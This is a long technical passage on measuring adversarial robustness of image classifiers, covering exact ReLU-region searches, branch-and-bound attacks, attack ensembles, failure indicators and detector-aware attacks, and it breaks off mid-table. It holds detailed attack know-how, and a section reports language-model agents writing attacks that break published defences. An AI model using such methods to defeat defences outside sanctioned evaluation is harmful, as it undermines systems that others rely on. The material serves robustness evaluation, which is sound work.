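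In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu later found mistakes in how researchers had backpropagated through diffusion purifiers. After they corrected these mistakes, adaptive attacks that followed the classifier's loss back through the purifier greatly reduced its measured robustness. Much of the resistance that intermediate losses were meant to overcome had come from faulty gradients.

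## How much do even the strongest attacks miss?

Every robust accuracy in the comparisons so far is an upper bound, so comparing two of them shows only which is tighter. When LAFEAT beats AutoAttack by ten images in 10,000, both bounds may be close to the true robust accuracy or far above it. An exhaustive search can find the true value on very small networks. On larger ones, researchers compare an attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks, which is still only an upper bound.

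### Fixing which units are on

Exhaustive search is possible because the hidden units in most image classifiers are rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output max(0, u) for an input u. A ReLU is on when u is positive and off otherwise. An image's activation pattern is the list of which units are on for that image.

Once we fix the pattern, every ReLU either copies its input or outputs zero, so each logit becomes a linear function of the image:

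z = Vx + a,

where V and a depend only on the pattern. The images that share a pattern form a flat-sided region, because the condition for each unit to be on or off is also linear. Within one region, finding the lowest margin against a given rival class under the l-infinity limit is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. An attacker who did this for every region and every rival would know for certain whether an adversarial example exists.

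Suppose the image is a single number x, which may range from −2 to 2, and the margin is

m(x) = 1 + 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 3·ReLU(−x − 1) − 0.25·ReLU(x).

Three units have eight possible patterns, but apart from boundary points only three of them can occur:

| Units on | Range of x | Margin | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0 to 2 | 1 − 0.25x | 0.5 |
| First | −1 to 0 | 1 − 0.5x | 1 |
| First and second | −2 to −1 | 4 + 2.5x | −1 |

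PGD uses only the slope in its current region. If it starts at 0.1, it moves right to x = 2, where the margin is still 0.5, so it finds no error. Solving all three regions finds the error at x = −2 and gives the smallest change that reaches the class boundary, 1.6.

This search uses hidden units differently from LAFEAT. It still minimises the margin at the output, and it uses activation patterns only to divide the problem into pieces that a solver can finish. If it finds errors that PGD on the same margin missed, the cause is PGD's search, so the result doesn't show that an attack needs a loss on hidden features.

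### Searching without visiting every pattern

A network with 1,536 ReLUs has 2¹⁵³⁶ conceivable on/off patterns, or about 10⁴⁶². Most cannot be produced by any permitted image, but far too many remain to check one by one.

Branch and bound discards many patterns at once. It fixes some units as on or off and calculates one lower limit on the margin that holds for every pattern with those settings. In the example, if the second unit is off, the margin can't fall below 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the search can drop four of the eight patterns without solving any of them. Neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove a network robust, use the same method.

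*A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) turns branch-and-bound verification into an attack. A verifier usually works on the group of activation patterns with the worst bound, which makes its search wide and shallow. An attack needs a deep search, because an adversarial example appears only once every unit is fixed. This attack fixes several more units at a time, calculates bounds for thousands of groups in parallel and continues with a random selection that favours the lowest bounds. When enough units are fixed, it passes the smaller remaining problem to an exact solver.

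The attack also uses PGD's near misses, the images on which PGD brought the margin close to zero. It fixes units according to patterns the near misses share. A parallel search starts from the pattern of one near miss and frees some of its units. Zhang and colleagues designed the attack for images on which AutoAttack and similar attacks fail and verifiers can't prove robustness. It found adversarial examples that searches over the image had missed, and was about ten times faster than a general-purpose solver but slower than ordinary attacks. Zhang and colleagues have since built it into the verifier α,β-CROWN.

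Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, search the patterns differently. They first relax the problem by letting each ReLU's output lie anywhere in a triangle around its true graph. This makes the problem linear, but a solution may give a unit an output that it could never produce. For a unit with input u and output v, they measure the error as

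E = min(v − u, v),

which is zero exactly when v = max(0, u). If u is 0 and v is 0.5, for example, the error is 0.5. When the errors of all the units add up to zero, the solution is a real adversarial example.

The sum is hard to minimise directly because of the "min" in each term. Wu and colleagues choose one of the two expressions for every unit, which amounts to guessing its state, and solve the resulting linear program. They then switch the choice for one random unit and solve again. They always accept a switch that lowers the total error and sometimes accept one that raises it, so the search can continue when no single switch lowers the error. If this fails, they split the problem by fixing one unit's state and try again on each part.

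### How far attacks are from the exact answer

Wu and colleagues used this method to check AutoAttack on three MNIST classifiers, with 40 correctly classified images per classifier. They first found the smallest l-infinity change that AutoAttack could use to cause an error. Then they looked for an adversarial example within a limit 2% smaller, and kept lowering the limit until the solver proved that none existed or ran for 30 minutes without an answer.

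The search found a smaller change than AutoAttack had for 53.3% of the 120 images. The average reduction was 26.3%, the median 22% and the largest 58%. AutoAttack may have missed even more, because the search considered only the wrong class that AutoAttack had reached, and a smaller change might lead to a different wrong class. The search may also have run out of time on the images where it found no improvement.

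These figures describe the size of the smallest harmful change, and errors in that size affect robust accuracy only near the chosen limit. Suppose AutoAttack needs a change of 0.10 for an image when 0.074 would be enough. The image would wrongly count as robust at a limit of 0.08, but the result would be correct at 0.05 or 0.12.

An error of this size could still matter greatly. On TRADES, AutoAttack's score fell by 0.54 points when the limit rose from 0.031 to 8/255. At that rate, AutoAttack would need changes of between 8/255 and 10.8/255 to cause errors on around 16% of the test images. If changes 26% smaller were enough for about half of those images, the network's true robust accuracy would be roughly eight points below AutoAttack's figure. No attack has come close to finding that many extra errors on TRADES, and LAFEAT found ten. Wu and colleagues also tested very different networks,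 which were fully connected with between 512 and 1,536 ReLUs, and the study doesn't describe them as robustly trained. The result shows that AutoAttack can miss a lot, but we can't use it to estimate how much AutoAttack misses on a large defended model.

An earlier comparison found smaller errors. In *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, Croce and Hein (2018) calculated the exact smallest change that would alter the classification of each of 50 images, using two tiny MNIST classifiers with 50 and 65 hidden units. They measured changes by the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack, then the standard method for finding small changes, found changes that were on average 2.7% larger than the optimum for one network and 6.9% larger for the other. In the worst cases, they were about 45% larger.

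Croce and Hein's own attack picks random points near the best adversarial images found so far, identifies the region around each point, and finds the smallest change within that region that causes a misclassification. On the two tiny networks, it found the exact optimum for all 50 images in about two seconds or less per image, while the exact solver needed more than 1,000 seconds.

They then ran the region search on 18 larger networks with up to 10,240 hidden units, half of them adversarially trained. On 16 of the 18, the Carlini–Wagner attack's changes were on average between 1.3% and 9.0% larger than the region search's. Adversarial training made no consistent difference to that gap. But the region search no longer reliably found the smallest possible change. On one adversarially trained network, the Carlini–Wagner attack found a change at least 5% smaller for 79 of 1,000 images. After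 six further runs, the region search had beaten the Carlini–Wagner result on only 24 of those 79.

Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, extended the method to convolutional and residual networks with up to 2.8 million neurons. They solved each region only approximately, on a graphics processor, and checked 400 or 500 regions. The established attacks, including PGD, sometimes greatly overestimated robustness to l2 changes, especially on networks trained to resist l-infinity changes and on provably robust ones. That comparison predates AutoAttack. Because the method checked so few regions, it also no longer gives an exact measure of robustness at this scale, only another upper bound.

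### Adding the pattern to a gradient attack

An attacker can also use activation patterns without an exact solver. Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, give each ReLU an adjustable switch η between 0 and 1, and build a smooth copy of the network in which these switches control the units. Their attack changes the image and the switches together, minimising

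−J(f̄(x, η)) + β · (disagreement between the switches and the real units),

where J is the classification loss and f̄ the smooth copy. The first term can move a switch towards a setting that would raise the loss, even if the current image doesn't produce that setting. The second then pulls the image towards the region where the real unit has that state. Since the disagreement depends on the hidden units' values, this counts as a layer-aware attack.

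On an adversarially trained MNIST network with a perturbation limit of 0.2, PGD succeeded on 4.92% of images and Yu and Gao's attack on 27.93%. On ordinarily trained networks, the two attacks did about equally well. The 23-point gap is strong evidence that PGD was failing on the robust network, but it provides little evidence about stronger attacks, because Yu and Gao compared theirs only with PGD and the one-step attack. AutoAttack might have found many of the same errors without using the hidden units.

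The extra switches make each step slower. On CIFAR-10, the attack adjusts 23,552 numbers instead of 3,072, and a step takes about 13 times as long as a PGD step. On ImageNet, Yu and Gao used switches only for the last layer of a standard pretrained network, so the attack remains untested on large robust classifiers.

### Why exact answers stop at small networks

The difficulty of an exact search depends mostly on how many units are unstable, meaning that some permitted images turn them on and others turn them off. A unit that stays on or stays off for every permitted image needs no branching. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, a 2022 conference paper, explains that fixing a single unit simplifies the problem less when many others remain unstable. The bounds are also looser when many units are unstable, so the search can discard fewer groups. Some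 training methods keep the number of unstable units low to make verification easier, but most large defended models weren't trained this way.

Wu and colleagues' timings show this problem even in small networks. With an hour for each question, their best single configuration answered 70 of 90 questions about the MNIST network with 512 ReLUs, but only 35 of 90 about the one with 1,536. On a CIFAR-10 network with 5,196 ReLUs, it answered 51 of 90. The wide residual networks common in robustness research have hundreds of thousands of units in their first group of layers alone, so these methods cannot practically compute exact robust accuracy for the models at the top of RobustBench.

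### The attack frontier

For large networks, the usual substitute is the best result from a pool of attacks. AttackBench, which Cinà, Pintor and colleagues describe in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), compares 102 attacks on nine networks in this way. It gives every attack the same maximum number of queries, each a forward or backward pass through the network.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use AttackBench's measure to build combinations of attacks. Their pool consists of minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error. If attack a needs a change of size dₐ(x) for image x, the pool's best result is

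d*(x) = min over a of dₐ(x).

For each limit ε, they then calculate the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that have d*(x) > ε. The resulting curve, called the attack frontier, gives the lowest robust accuracy that the pool can establish at each limit.

The Attack Optimality Index compares a single attack's curve with the frontier. Let c be the accuracy on unaltered images and ε₀ the smallest limit at which the frontier reaches zero. Let Aₐ and A* be the areas under the attack's curve and the frontier between 0 and ε₀. Then

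AOI = (c·ε₀ − Aₐ) / (c·ε₀ − A*).

An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 1. If c is 0.9, ε₀ is 20 steps on the pixel scale, and the areas are 8.5 for the attack and 8 for the frontier, then cε₀ is 18 and the index is (18 − 8.5)/(18 − 8) = 0.95.

An attack with a high index can still have an important error at one limit. In this example, an attack with an index of 0.995 has an excess area of 0.05. It could match the frontier everywhere except in a range two steps wide, where it would overestimate robust accuracy by 2.5 points. That range might include the limit that papers usually report.

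Scionis and colleagues built ensembles by dividing a fixed total of queries among the attacks. Their greedy procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack raises the index most per added query. They tuned the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model. The table compares AutoAttack with the largest ensembles, which use 12,000 queries, on the 13 test models. The l1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

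| Norm | Index equal or better | Robust accuracy equal or lower | Average difference in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

(The accuracies are for the standard limit under each norm.)

Under the l-infinity limit, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard setting, although it used at most 6,691 queries. The ensembles were at a disadvantage there because Scionis and colleagues tuned them for the whole curve rather than for one limit. The index favored the ensembles, however, because the pool they came from also defined the frontier and did not include AutoAttack. AutoAttack's curve was also approximate, with straight lines joining its results at ten limits.

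AutoAttack missed much more under the l2 norm. It left one ImageNet model with a robust accuracy of 20.3%, which the ensemble lowered to 15.5%. That model had been trained against l-infinity changes, like the models for which Croce, Rauber and Hein had found large overestimates seven years earlier. AutoAttack's close agreement with the pool under the l-infinity limit evidently doesn't carry over to other kinds of change.

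A pool of attacks can also correct for faulty software. Cinà and colleagues found that Auto-PGD's optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, because of details such as the loss and the number of restarts. The frontier keeps the better result for each image, so a weak implementation doesn't affect it. An evaluator who ran only the weak implementation would badly overestimate the model's robustness.

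### Seventeen attacks together

A pool of fixed-limit attacks gives a similar picture for the strongest CIFAR-10 models. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, began with a new attack on the output, the probability margin attack. It follows the two stages of margin decomposition but measures the margin in probabilities instead of logits:

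L = p_max − p_y,

where p_max is the largest probability among the wrong classes. Its gradient is

∇L = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max).

The first part is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, which raises all the wrong classes. The second raises the leading rival and lowers the rest. As the rival catches up, p_max grows and the attack concentrates on that class. (On an extremely confident network both parts become tiny, so inflated logits and rounding could spoil this loss much as they spoil cross-entropy.)

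On the ten CIFAR-10 models that led RobustBench at the time, the attack alone left robust accuracies between 0.03 percentage points below AutoAttack's and 0.37 points above, in about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. Xie and colleagues then added 16 other attacks one at a time, counting an image as robust only if every attack failed on it.

| Model | AutoAttack | Probability margin attack | All 17 attacks |
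|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked model | 71.10% | 71.10% | 71.00% |
| "Mixing" | 68.06% | 68.43% | 67.07% |
| Tenth-ranked model | 64.68% | 64.69% | 64.52% |

The full pool of 17 attacks lowered AutoAttack's score by 0.99 points on "Mixing" and by 0.07 to 0.18 points on the other nine models. The probability margin attack alone came within a point of the pool on those nine models but was 1.36 points short on "Mixing", although Xie and colleagues say that one attack comes within a point of all 17. A single attack can therefore nearly match the pool on most models and still miss over a hundred images on another.

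### What agreement between attacks can prove

On the highest-ranked model, the first seven attacks lowered robust accuracy to 71.00%, and the remaining ten did not lower it further. Because the attacks do not fail independently of one another, this result does not justify concluding that the model has no other weaknesses.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. The same method can estimate how many errors a network has from the overlap between two attacks. If each attack finds 100 errors and 98 are the same, the estimated total is 100 × 100/98, or about 102. But if the network has 50 more errors that neither attack can reach because the gradient leads away from them, the estimate is still about 102, while the true total is about 150.

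A hundred restarts of PGD gave similar results against the adversarial interpolation defence because they shared a fault, and margin decomposition then found far more errors. Xie and colleagues' pool of attacks is more varied, with six losses and several ways of taking steps, but all 17 attacks follow gradients from the network's output. It doesn't include Square Attack, the only attack in AutoAttack that doesn't use gradients. Scionis and colleagues' pool also contains only gradient-based attacks, and they warn that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure their gradients.

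Neither pool includes a layer-aware attack. Xie and colleagues discuss LAFEAT as earlier work but didn't run it. Under the l-infinity limit, Scionis and colleagues used two other minimum-norm attacks and an adapted form of Auto-PGD, all aimed at the output. So we can't tell from the frontier whether attacks on hidden features would find more errors.

The sizes of the gains also don't show whether LAFEAT and the 17 output attacks find the same kind of leftover error. On most of the CIFAR-10 defences in its benchmark, LAFEAT's lead over AutoAttack was about as small as the lead of the 17 attacks on nine newer models. Running LAFEAT on the images that survived all 17 attacks would help answer the question, since any success there would be an error that all of them had missed.

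## Which attacks should be run on a defended classifier?

No pool of attacks can prove that a large classifier is robust, so an evaluator has to decide which ones are worth the computing time. Running each attack only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks saves a lot of computation, because the slower attacks then run on fewer images. The table gives one sensible order, with the rough amount of computation per image for a CIFAR-10 model.

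| Step | Reason | Rough cost per image |
|---|---|---|
| Test the attack images with a separate program | Faulty code can break the perturbation limit | One forward pass |
| Run AutoAttack and at least one attack with a different loss | Every loss fails on some models | Up to 8,300 forward passes for AutoAttack, and 1,800 passes for nine targeted runs of 100 steps |
| Look for signs of a failed search | Attacks with the same fault can agree on a wrong figure | Little beyond the attacks themselves |
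| List the parts that affect the decision | An attack may ignore a detector or stop at a blocked gradient | A person's time |
| Add an adaptive or layer-aware attack if the signs or the list call for one | The standard attacks don't fit every defence | Up to 12,000 passes for LAFEAT, plus training |
| Count an image as robust only if every attack failed on it | Different attacks fool different images | None |

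Much of this comes from a checklist that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues published in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item, and some of the strongest defences do not pass them all.

### Testing the attack images

The program that checks the images should not share code with the attack. It compares each altered image with the original, confirms that no pixel value has changed by more than ε or left the valid range, and runs the complete defended model on the altered image. If the evaluator stores the images in a format that rounds pixel values, the test should use the stored versions, because rounding can undo a misclassification. Zhang and colleagues, whose first attack on the CrossMax defence had exceeded the ε limit, concluded that attacks also need rigorous testing.

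Bugs can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last image of a run, even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. Keeping the best image from the whole run fixes this.

An evaluator can also plant errors in the defended model and see whether the attack finds them, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes. If the attack misses the planted errors, its failure to find errors in the unmodified model is little evidence of robustness. Passing the test is weaker evidence about the attack than failing it, since planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. The original attack on the CrossMax defence failed this kind of test.

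### Several losses, several targets

AutoAttack is a sensible start for any model with a usable gradient and no randomness. An evaluator should add an attack that fails for different reasons than AutoAttack does, such as margin decomposition or a plain margin loss aimed at each wrong class in turn. Carlini and colleagues advise against running near-duplicates, such as PGD with and without a random start.

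Pintor and colleagues' tests show how badly an attack can fail when it relies on a single loss. They ran Auto-PGD with two losses on several published defences, using 100 images per defence, and repaired the faults they found in each defence's original evaluation. The table gives the robust accuracies for four of the defences.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
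|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" (one of its detectors) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Defensive distillation saturates the probabilities, which makes cross-entropy ineffective as an attack loss, while DLR still works. The last two defences reject suspicious images, and cross-entropy did far better than DLR against them. Pintor and colleagues traced DLR's weakness on deep neural rejection to the loss's denominator, which is a difference between logits. The defence gives an unfamiliar image almost equal scores for all classes, so this difference becomes tiny and the loss saturates.

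Targeted runs take most of the time in a strong evaluation. *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, April 2026) describes a faster substitute, which starts Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and then switches to the untargeted DLR loss. The best version adds a few steps between the two losses. At each added step, the attack picks the class with the tenth-highest logit and maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss for that class, until the choice of class stabilises.

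They describe this as pushing the image away from that class. It may also help by lowering the true class's logit, which the ordinary targeted loss can raise when the target class ranks low.

On one strong CIFAR-10 network, the hybrid attack reduced robust accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds on an H100 GPU, while the targeted attack reduced it to 67.29% in 1,938 seconds. The gap was wider on SVHN, where the hybrid reduced robust accuracy to 64.72% and the targeted attack to 64.02%. On networks from RobustBench, Al-Najjar and Jelasity ran the hybrid with five restarts, which took somewhat more than half as long as the targeted attack.

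Their own figures give little support for their suggestion to replace AutoAttack's untargeted DLR attack with the hybrid. When each was combined with the targeted attack, the results differed by at most 0.08 points, and the running time hardly changed. The hybrid is more useful on its own, for checking many versions of a model during development.

### Signs of a failed search

If attacks work properly, many steps should beat one step, and a larger perturbation limit should never make an attack less successful. With a limit of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no model can do better than guessing. Carlini and colleagues also recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack finds more errors. They say that at a limit of 8/255, gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, while attacks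 without gradients may need more than 100,000 queries.

An attack that uses gradients has more information than one that doesn't, so it should do better on nearly every image. If a gradient-free attack finds errors that the gradient-based attack missed, the gradient is probably misleading. The two attacks have to be compared image by image, because they can have the same average success rate while fooling different images.

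Pintor and colleagues turned such checks into six indicators that a program can compute:

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Rounding, or a part with no useful slope | Use the logits directly, or replace the part in the backward pass |
| The loss varies by 10% or more among nearby points | Randomness or a jagged loss | Average the gradient over random changes |
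| The run found an error but returned a correctly classified image | Faulty attack code | Keep the best image |
| The last ten steps gave at least 1% of the total progress | The run was too short or its steps too small | More steps or larger ones |
| The image fools a substitute model but not the real one | The attack left out part of the defence | Attack the whole defence |
| The attack fails even without a perturbation limit | The loss leads to a dead end | Change the loss |

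For the second sign, they draw 100 points very close to the image and calculate

V(x) = min( average of |L₀ − Lᵢ| / |L₀|, 1 ),

where L₀ is the loss at the image and Lᵢ the loss at a nearby point. If L₀ is 2 and the nearby losses differ from it by 0.3 on average, V is 0.15 and the sign is present. For the fourth, suppose the best loss rises by 2 over the whole run and by 0.1 in the last ten steps. That is 5% of the progress, so the attack should continue.

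The indicators take little computation to check. Pintor and colleagues test for useless gradients, jagged losses and dead ends on only ten images, and the other three indicators come from records of the attack itself. They recommend fixing useless gradients and jagged losses before running the full attack, because either problem would make that attack a waste of time.

The test without a limit is harder to interpret. It gave a warning for all six well-known robust models that Pintor and colleagues checked, and they concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, which seems too strong. One of the models was the network trained with extra unlabelled images. Without a limit, Auto-PGD failed on three or four of the ten images, yet LAFEAT later lowered AutoAttack's score on that defence by only 0.11 points at the usual limit. An attack may fail at large distances and still search a small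 region well. The test can also miss a real problem, since Ma and colleagues' four most imbalanced defences all passed it.

A warning from the indicators is a reason to try another loss, but the absence of a warning proves little. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge this limit, comparing their indicators to software tests, which catch known faults but don't show that a program has none.

### RobustBench's rules and warnings

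The maintainers of a public ranking can't design a new attack for every entry, so RobustBench accepts only models that meet three conditions set by Croce and colleagues. The gradient with respect to the image must generally be nonzero, the model must give the same output for the same image every time, and it must not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make attacks harder to run without making the model much more robust. Diffusion purifiers and the CrossMax defence both use randomness, so their AutoAttack scores aren't comparable with those in the ranking.

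AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even a permitted model. It gives a warning if Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues added this rule because of one model, whose creators had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and Square Attack accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered the figure to 7.40%.

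That model used k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each hidden layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations survive, so the gradient is accurate only over a very small distance. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image at each step, which reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network of this type to 0.16%. Their attack still used cross-entropy at the output, even though the fault lay in the hidden layers.

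RobustBench also accepts results from outside researchers. If another attack beats AutoAttack on a model, the ranking shows the lower accuracy in a separate column. These outside results matter most for unusual defences. On the ordinary adversarially trained models near the top, the known gains over AutoAttack are mostly around a tenth of a percentage point. The best CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's 2026 count still fails on almost a quarter of the test images, so these gains are far too small to account for the remaining errors.

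### Attacking the parts that make the decision

The list of parts should cover everything between the image and the final answer, including preprocessing, random choices, auxiliary classifiers, rules for combining predictions and tests for rejection. The evaluator needs to know whether each part can change the answer and whether a useful gradient passes through it. The safest way to find out is to read the code. Tramèr and colleagues studied the source code of all thirteen defences they attacked, and for one complicated defence they found the code more helpful than the theory behind it.

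Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences that had appeared at leading conferences, nearly all with an adaptive attack by their creators. Using known techniques, they substantially lowered the robust accuracy of every one, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. They recommend attacking the whole defence with one loss if gradients can pass through it, and adding further terms only when necessary. Any extra term competes with that loss for the same small change to the image, which is a reason not to add a hidden-layer loss by default.

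They also recommend a consistent loss, meaning one for which a higher value always brings the attack closer to success. A defence called asymmetrical adversarial training uses a separate detector for each class, and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives it a low score. Its creators tested it with an inconsistent loss. Their attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. It could therefore raise the cat detector's score while the classifier was predicting "ship", even though only the ship detector's score mattered.

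Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a wrong class, changed the image until the classifier predicted that class, and then raised the score of that class's detector. They repeated this for each wrong class. With the threshold set to reject 5% of ordinary images, the attack lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. In another version of the defence, where the detectors' scores also choose the class, a similar attack lowered robust accuracy from 55% to 37%.

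A layer-aware attack belongs in the evaluation if a hidden part of the model affects the decision but the output loss leaves it out. It is also worth trying if a part blocks the gradient and no simple substitute works. Otherwise, LAFEAT is an optional last step for images the model still classifies correctly after the other attacks. It may find another ten errors in 10,000 images, which matters for comparing two nearly tied models but hardly matters for deciding whether a defence works.

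### Attacks written by AI agents

Language-model agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues gave agents the code of published image defences and had them write attacks. They counted a defence as broken if an attack reduced its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on unaltered images. Together, the strongest agents broke 37% of the defences in their original research code and 87% of a separate set that researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises.

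An earlier version of the work by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reports where the agents got stuck. Each agent had to run the defence, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack and then extend it to PGD. The best agent on real code got 31 of 51 implementations running, made 22 differentiable and successfully attacked 11. In one case it replaced the gradient of a difficult part with the sum of the image's pixels, which produced a gradient that pointed in no useful direction. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow. The attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the language model.

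These agents used models from 2024 and 2025, so their scores underestimate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote white-box attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Having an agent attempt an adaptive attack costs a few dollars per defence, so it is easy to add to any evaluation. The images it produces need the same separate check as any others, and its failure to break a defence is weak evidence of robustness. The benchmark's definition of a break also excludes smaller errors. An attack that lowers a model's robust accuracy from 60% to 50% reveals a serious overestimate, but it wouldn't count as a break if the model scored 90% on unaltered images.

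### Reporting the result

Let c(a, x) be 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The figure to report is

average over x of [ min over a of c(a, x) ].

Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 40 out of 100, and another fools images 31 to 65. Separately, they reduce accuracy to 60% and 65%, but only 35 images survive both. Reporting the lower of the two accuracies would overstate robustness by 25 percentage points.

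If a model has a random component, the evaluator should test each finished image again with fresh randomness and report the average. Tramèr and colleagues studied a classifier that got unaltered images wrong 5% to 10% of the time by chance alone, so an attacker who kept submitting the same image would eventually "succeed".

Carlini and colleagues also ask for the accuracy on unaltered images, the settings of every attack and a curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation limit. The curve can change which model looks best. When Scionis and colleagues moved away from RobustBench's standard limits, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ranking under the l2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under the l-infinity norm. An attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification gives the whole curve in one run. Under l2, even the ensemble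 of such attacks that used the fewest queries in their study, 4,000, matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 12 of 13 test models.

### Is AutoAttack too easy to detect?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack changes images so heavily that a simple detector can catch them. Their detector uses a standard classifier to look for traces of an attack in an image's spatial frequencies. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, one version caught every AutoAttack image but missed 53% of DeepFool images and 43% of Carlini–Wagner images. AutoAttack's images were also easier to detect at higher resolution, with the share that escaped falling from 11% for ImageNet pictures 32 pixels across to 4% for those 64 pixels across. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is unrealistically strong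 and might hold back useful defences.

The comparison isn't quite even, because DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that works, while AutoAttack's gradient attacks may change the image as much as the limit allows. Much smaller changes are usually enough to fool an undefended network. The detector also rejected some ordinary images. If the test contained equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images, the detector's published score implies that it rejected about 8% of the ordinary ones.

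Earlier work on adaptive attacks supplies the main reply. None of these attacks tried to evade the detector, and an attacker who knew about it would. Tramèr and colleagues faced the same situation with a detector that compares a model's logits before and after adding noise. Its creators had reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image so that its logits matched those of an ordinary image x_t from another class, by minimising

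‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖₂².

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none. PGD tends to produce unusually confident errors, while the Carlini–Wagner attack produces errors unusually close to the class boundary. A detector can learn to recognize either pattern, but an attacker doesn't have to produce images that fit it.

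AutoAttack is a reasonable test for classifiers without a detector, the kind RobustBench ranks, but a poor one for classifiers that have a detector. Lorenz and colleagues are right that results on tiny images may not carry over to practical systems.

### An example with label smoothing and a detector

Suppose a team trains a CIFAR-10 classifier with adversarial training and label smoothing, then adds a detector that reads one hidden layer. For each class c, the detector stores the average hidden features μ_c of the training images. When the classifier predicts c, the detector calculates

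D_c(x′) = ‖h(x′) − μ_c‖

and rejects the image if this distance exceeds a threshold τ.

Label smoothing affects training and adds no part to the finished model, so it gives no reason to attack a hidden layer. The evaluator runs margin decomposition because label smoothing can unbalance the gradient. The evaluator also runs an attack using the plain margin z_t − z_y for each wrong class t, because ties among the wrong classes weaken the untargeted DLR loss.

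Testing the detector does call for a layer-aware attack. If that attack raises the classification loss while lowering D for the currently predicted class, the two goals conflict at the start. The prediction is still correct then, so lowering D makes the features more typical of the true class.

For example, a single hidden feature might average 0 for dogs and 10 for cats, with the classifier answering "cat" above 5 and τ set to 4. A dog picture starts at 2, and the attacker can raise its feature to at most 7. While the prediction is "dog", the obvious loss pulls the feature towards 0. An attack on the classifier that stops at the first error might end at 5.2, but the detector rejects the image there because its distance from the cat average is 4.8, which exceeds τ. The attacker needs to reach at least 6 to bring that distance down to 4.

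Following Tramèr and colleagues, the evaluator fixes a target class t and maximises

z_t − max over i ≠ t of zᵢ, while this difference is below a small constant κ,

−D_t(x′), once it reaches κ.

In the example, this moves the feature past 5 to 7, where the distance is 3 and the detector accepts the wrong answer. If the later steps undo the classifier's error, the loss switches back. Nine targets with 200 steps each take 3,600 forward and backward passes per image.

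The evaluator then runs a gradient-free attack on the complete system. The last attack is feature matching, which uses ordinary images of other classes as guides. It suits this detector, but Tramèr and colleagues note that even matching the logits of another class's image is hard on an adversarially trained network, so the evaluator runs it only on the images for which every earlier attack failed.

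Suppose the system correctly classifies and accepts 850 of 1,000 unaltered images, and the attacks give these invented results:

| Attack | Successes against the whole system | New successes |
|---|---|---|
| Output attacks on the classifier alone | 30 | 30 |
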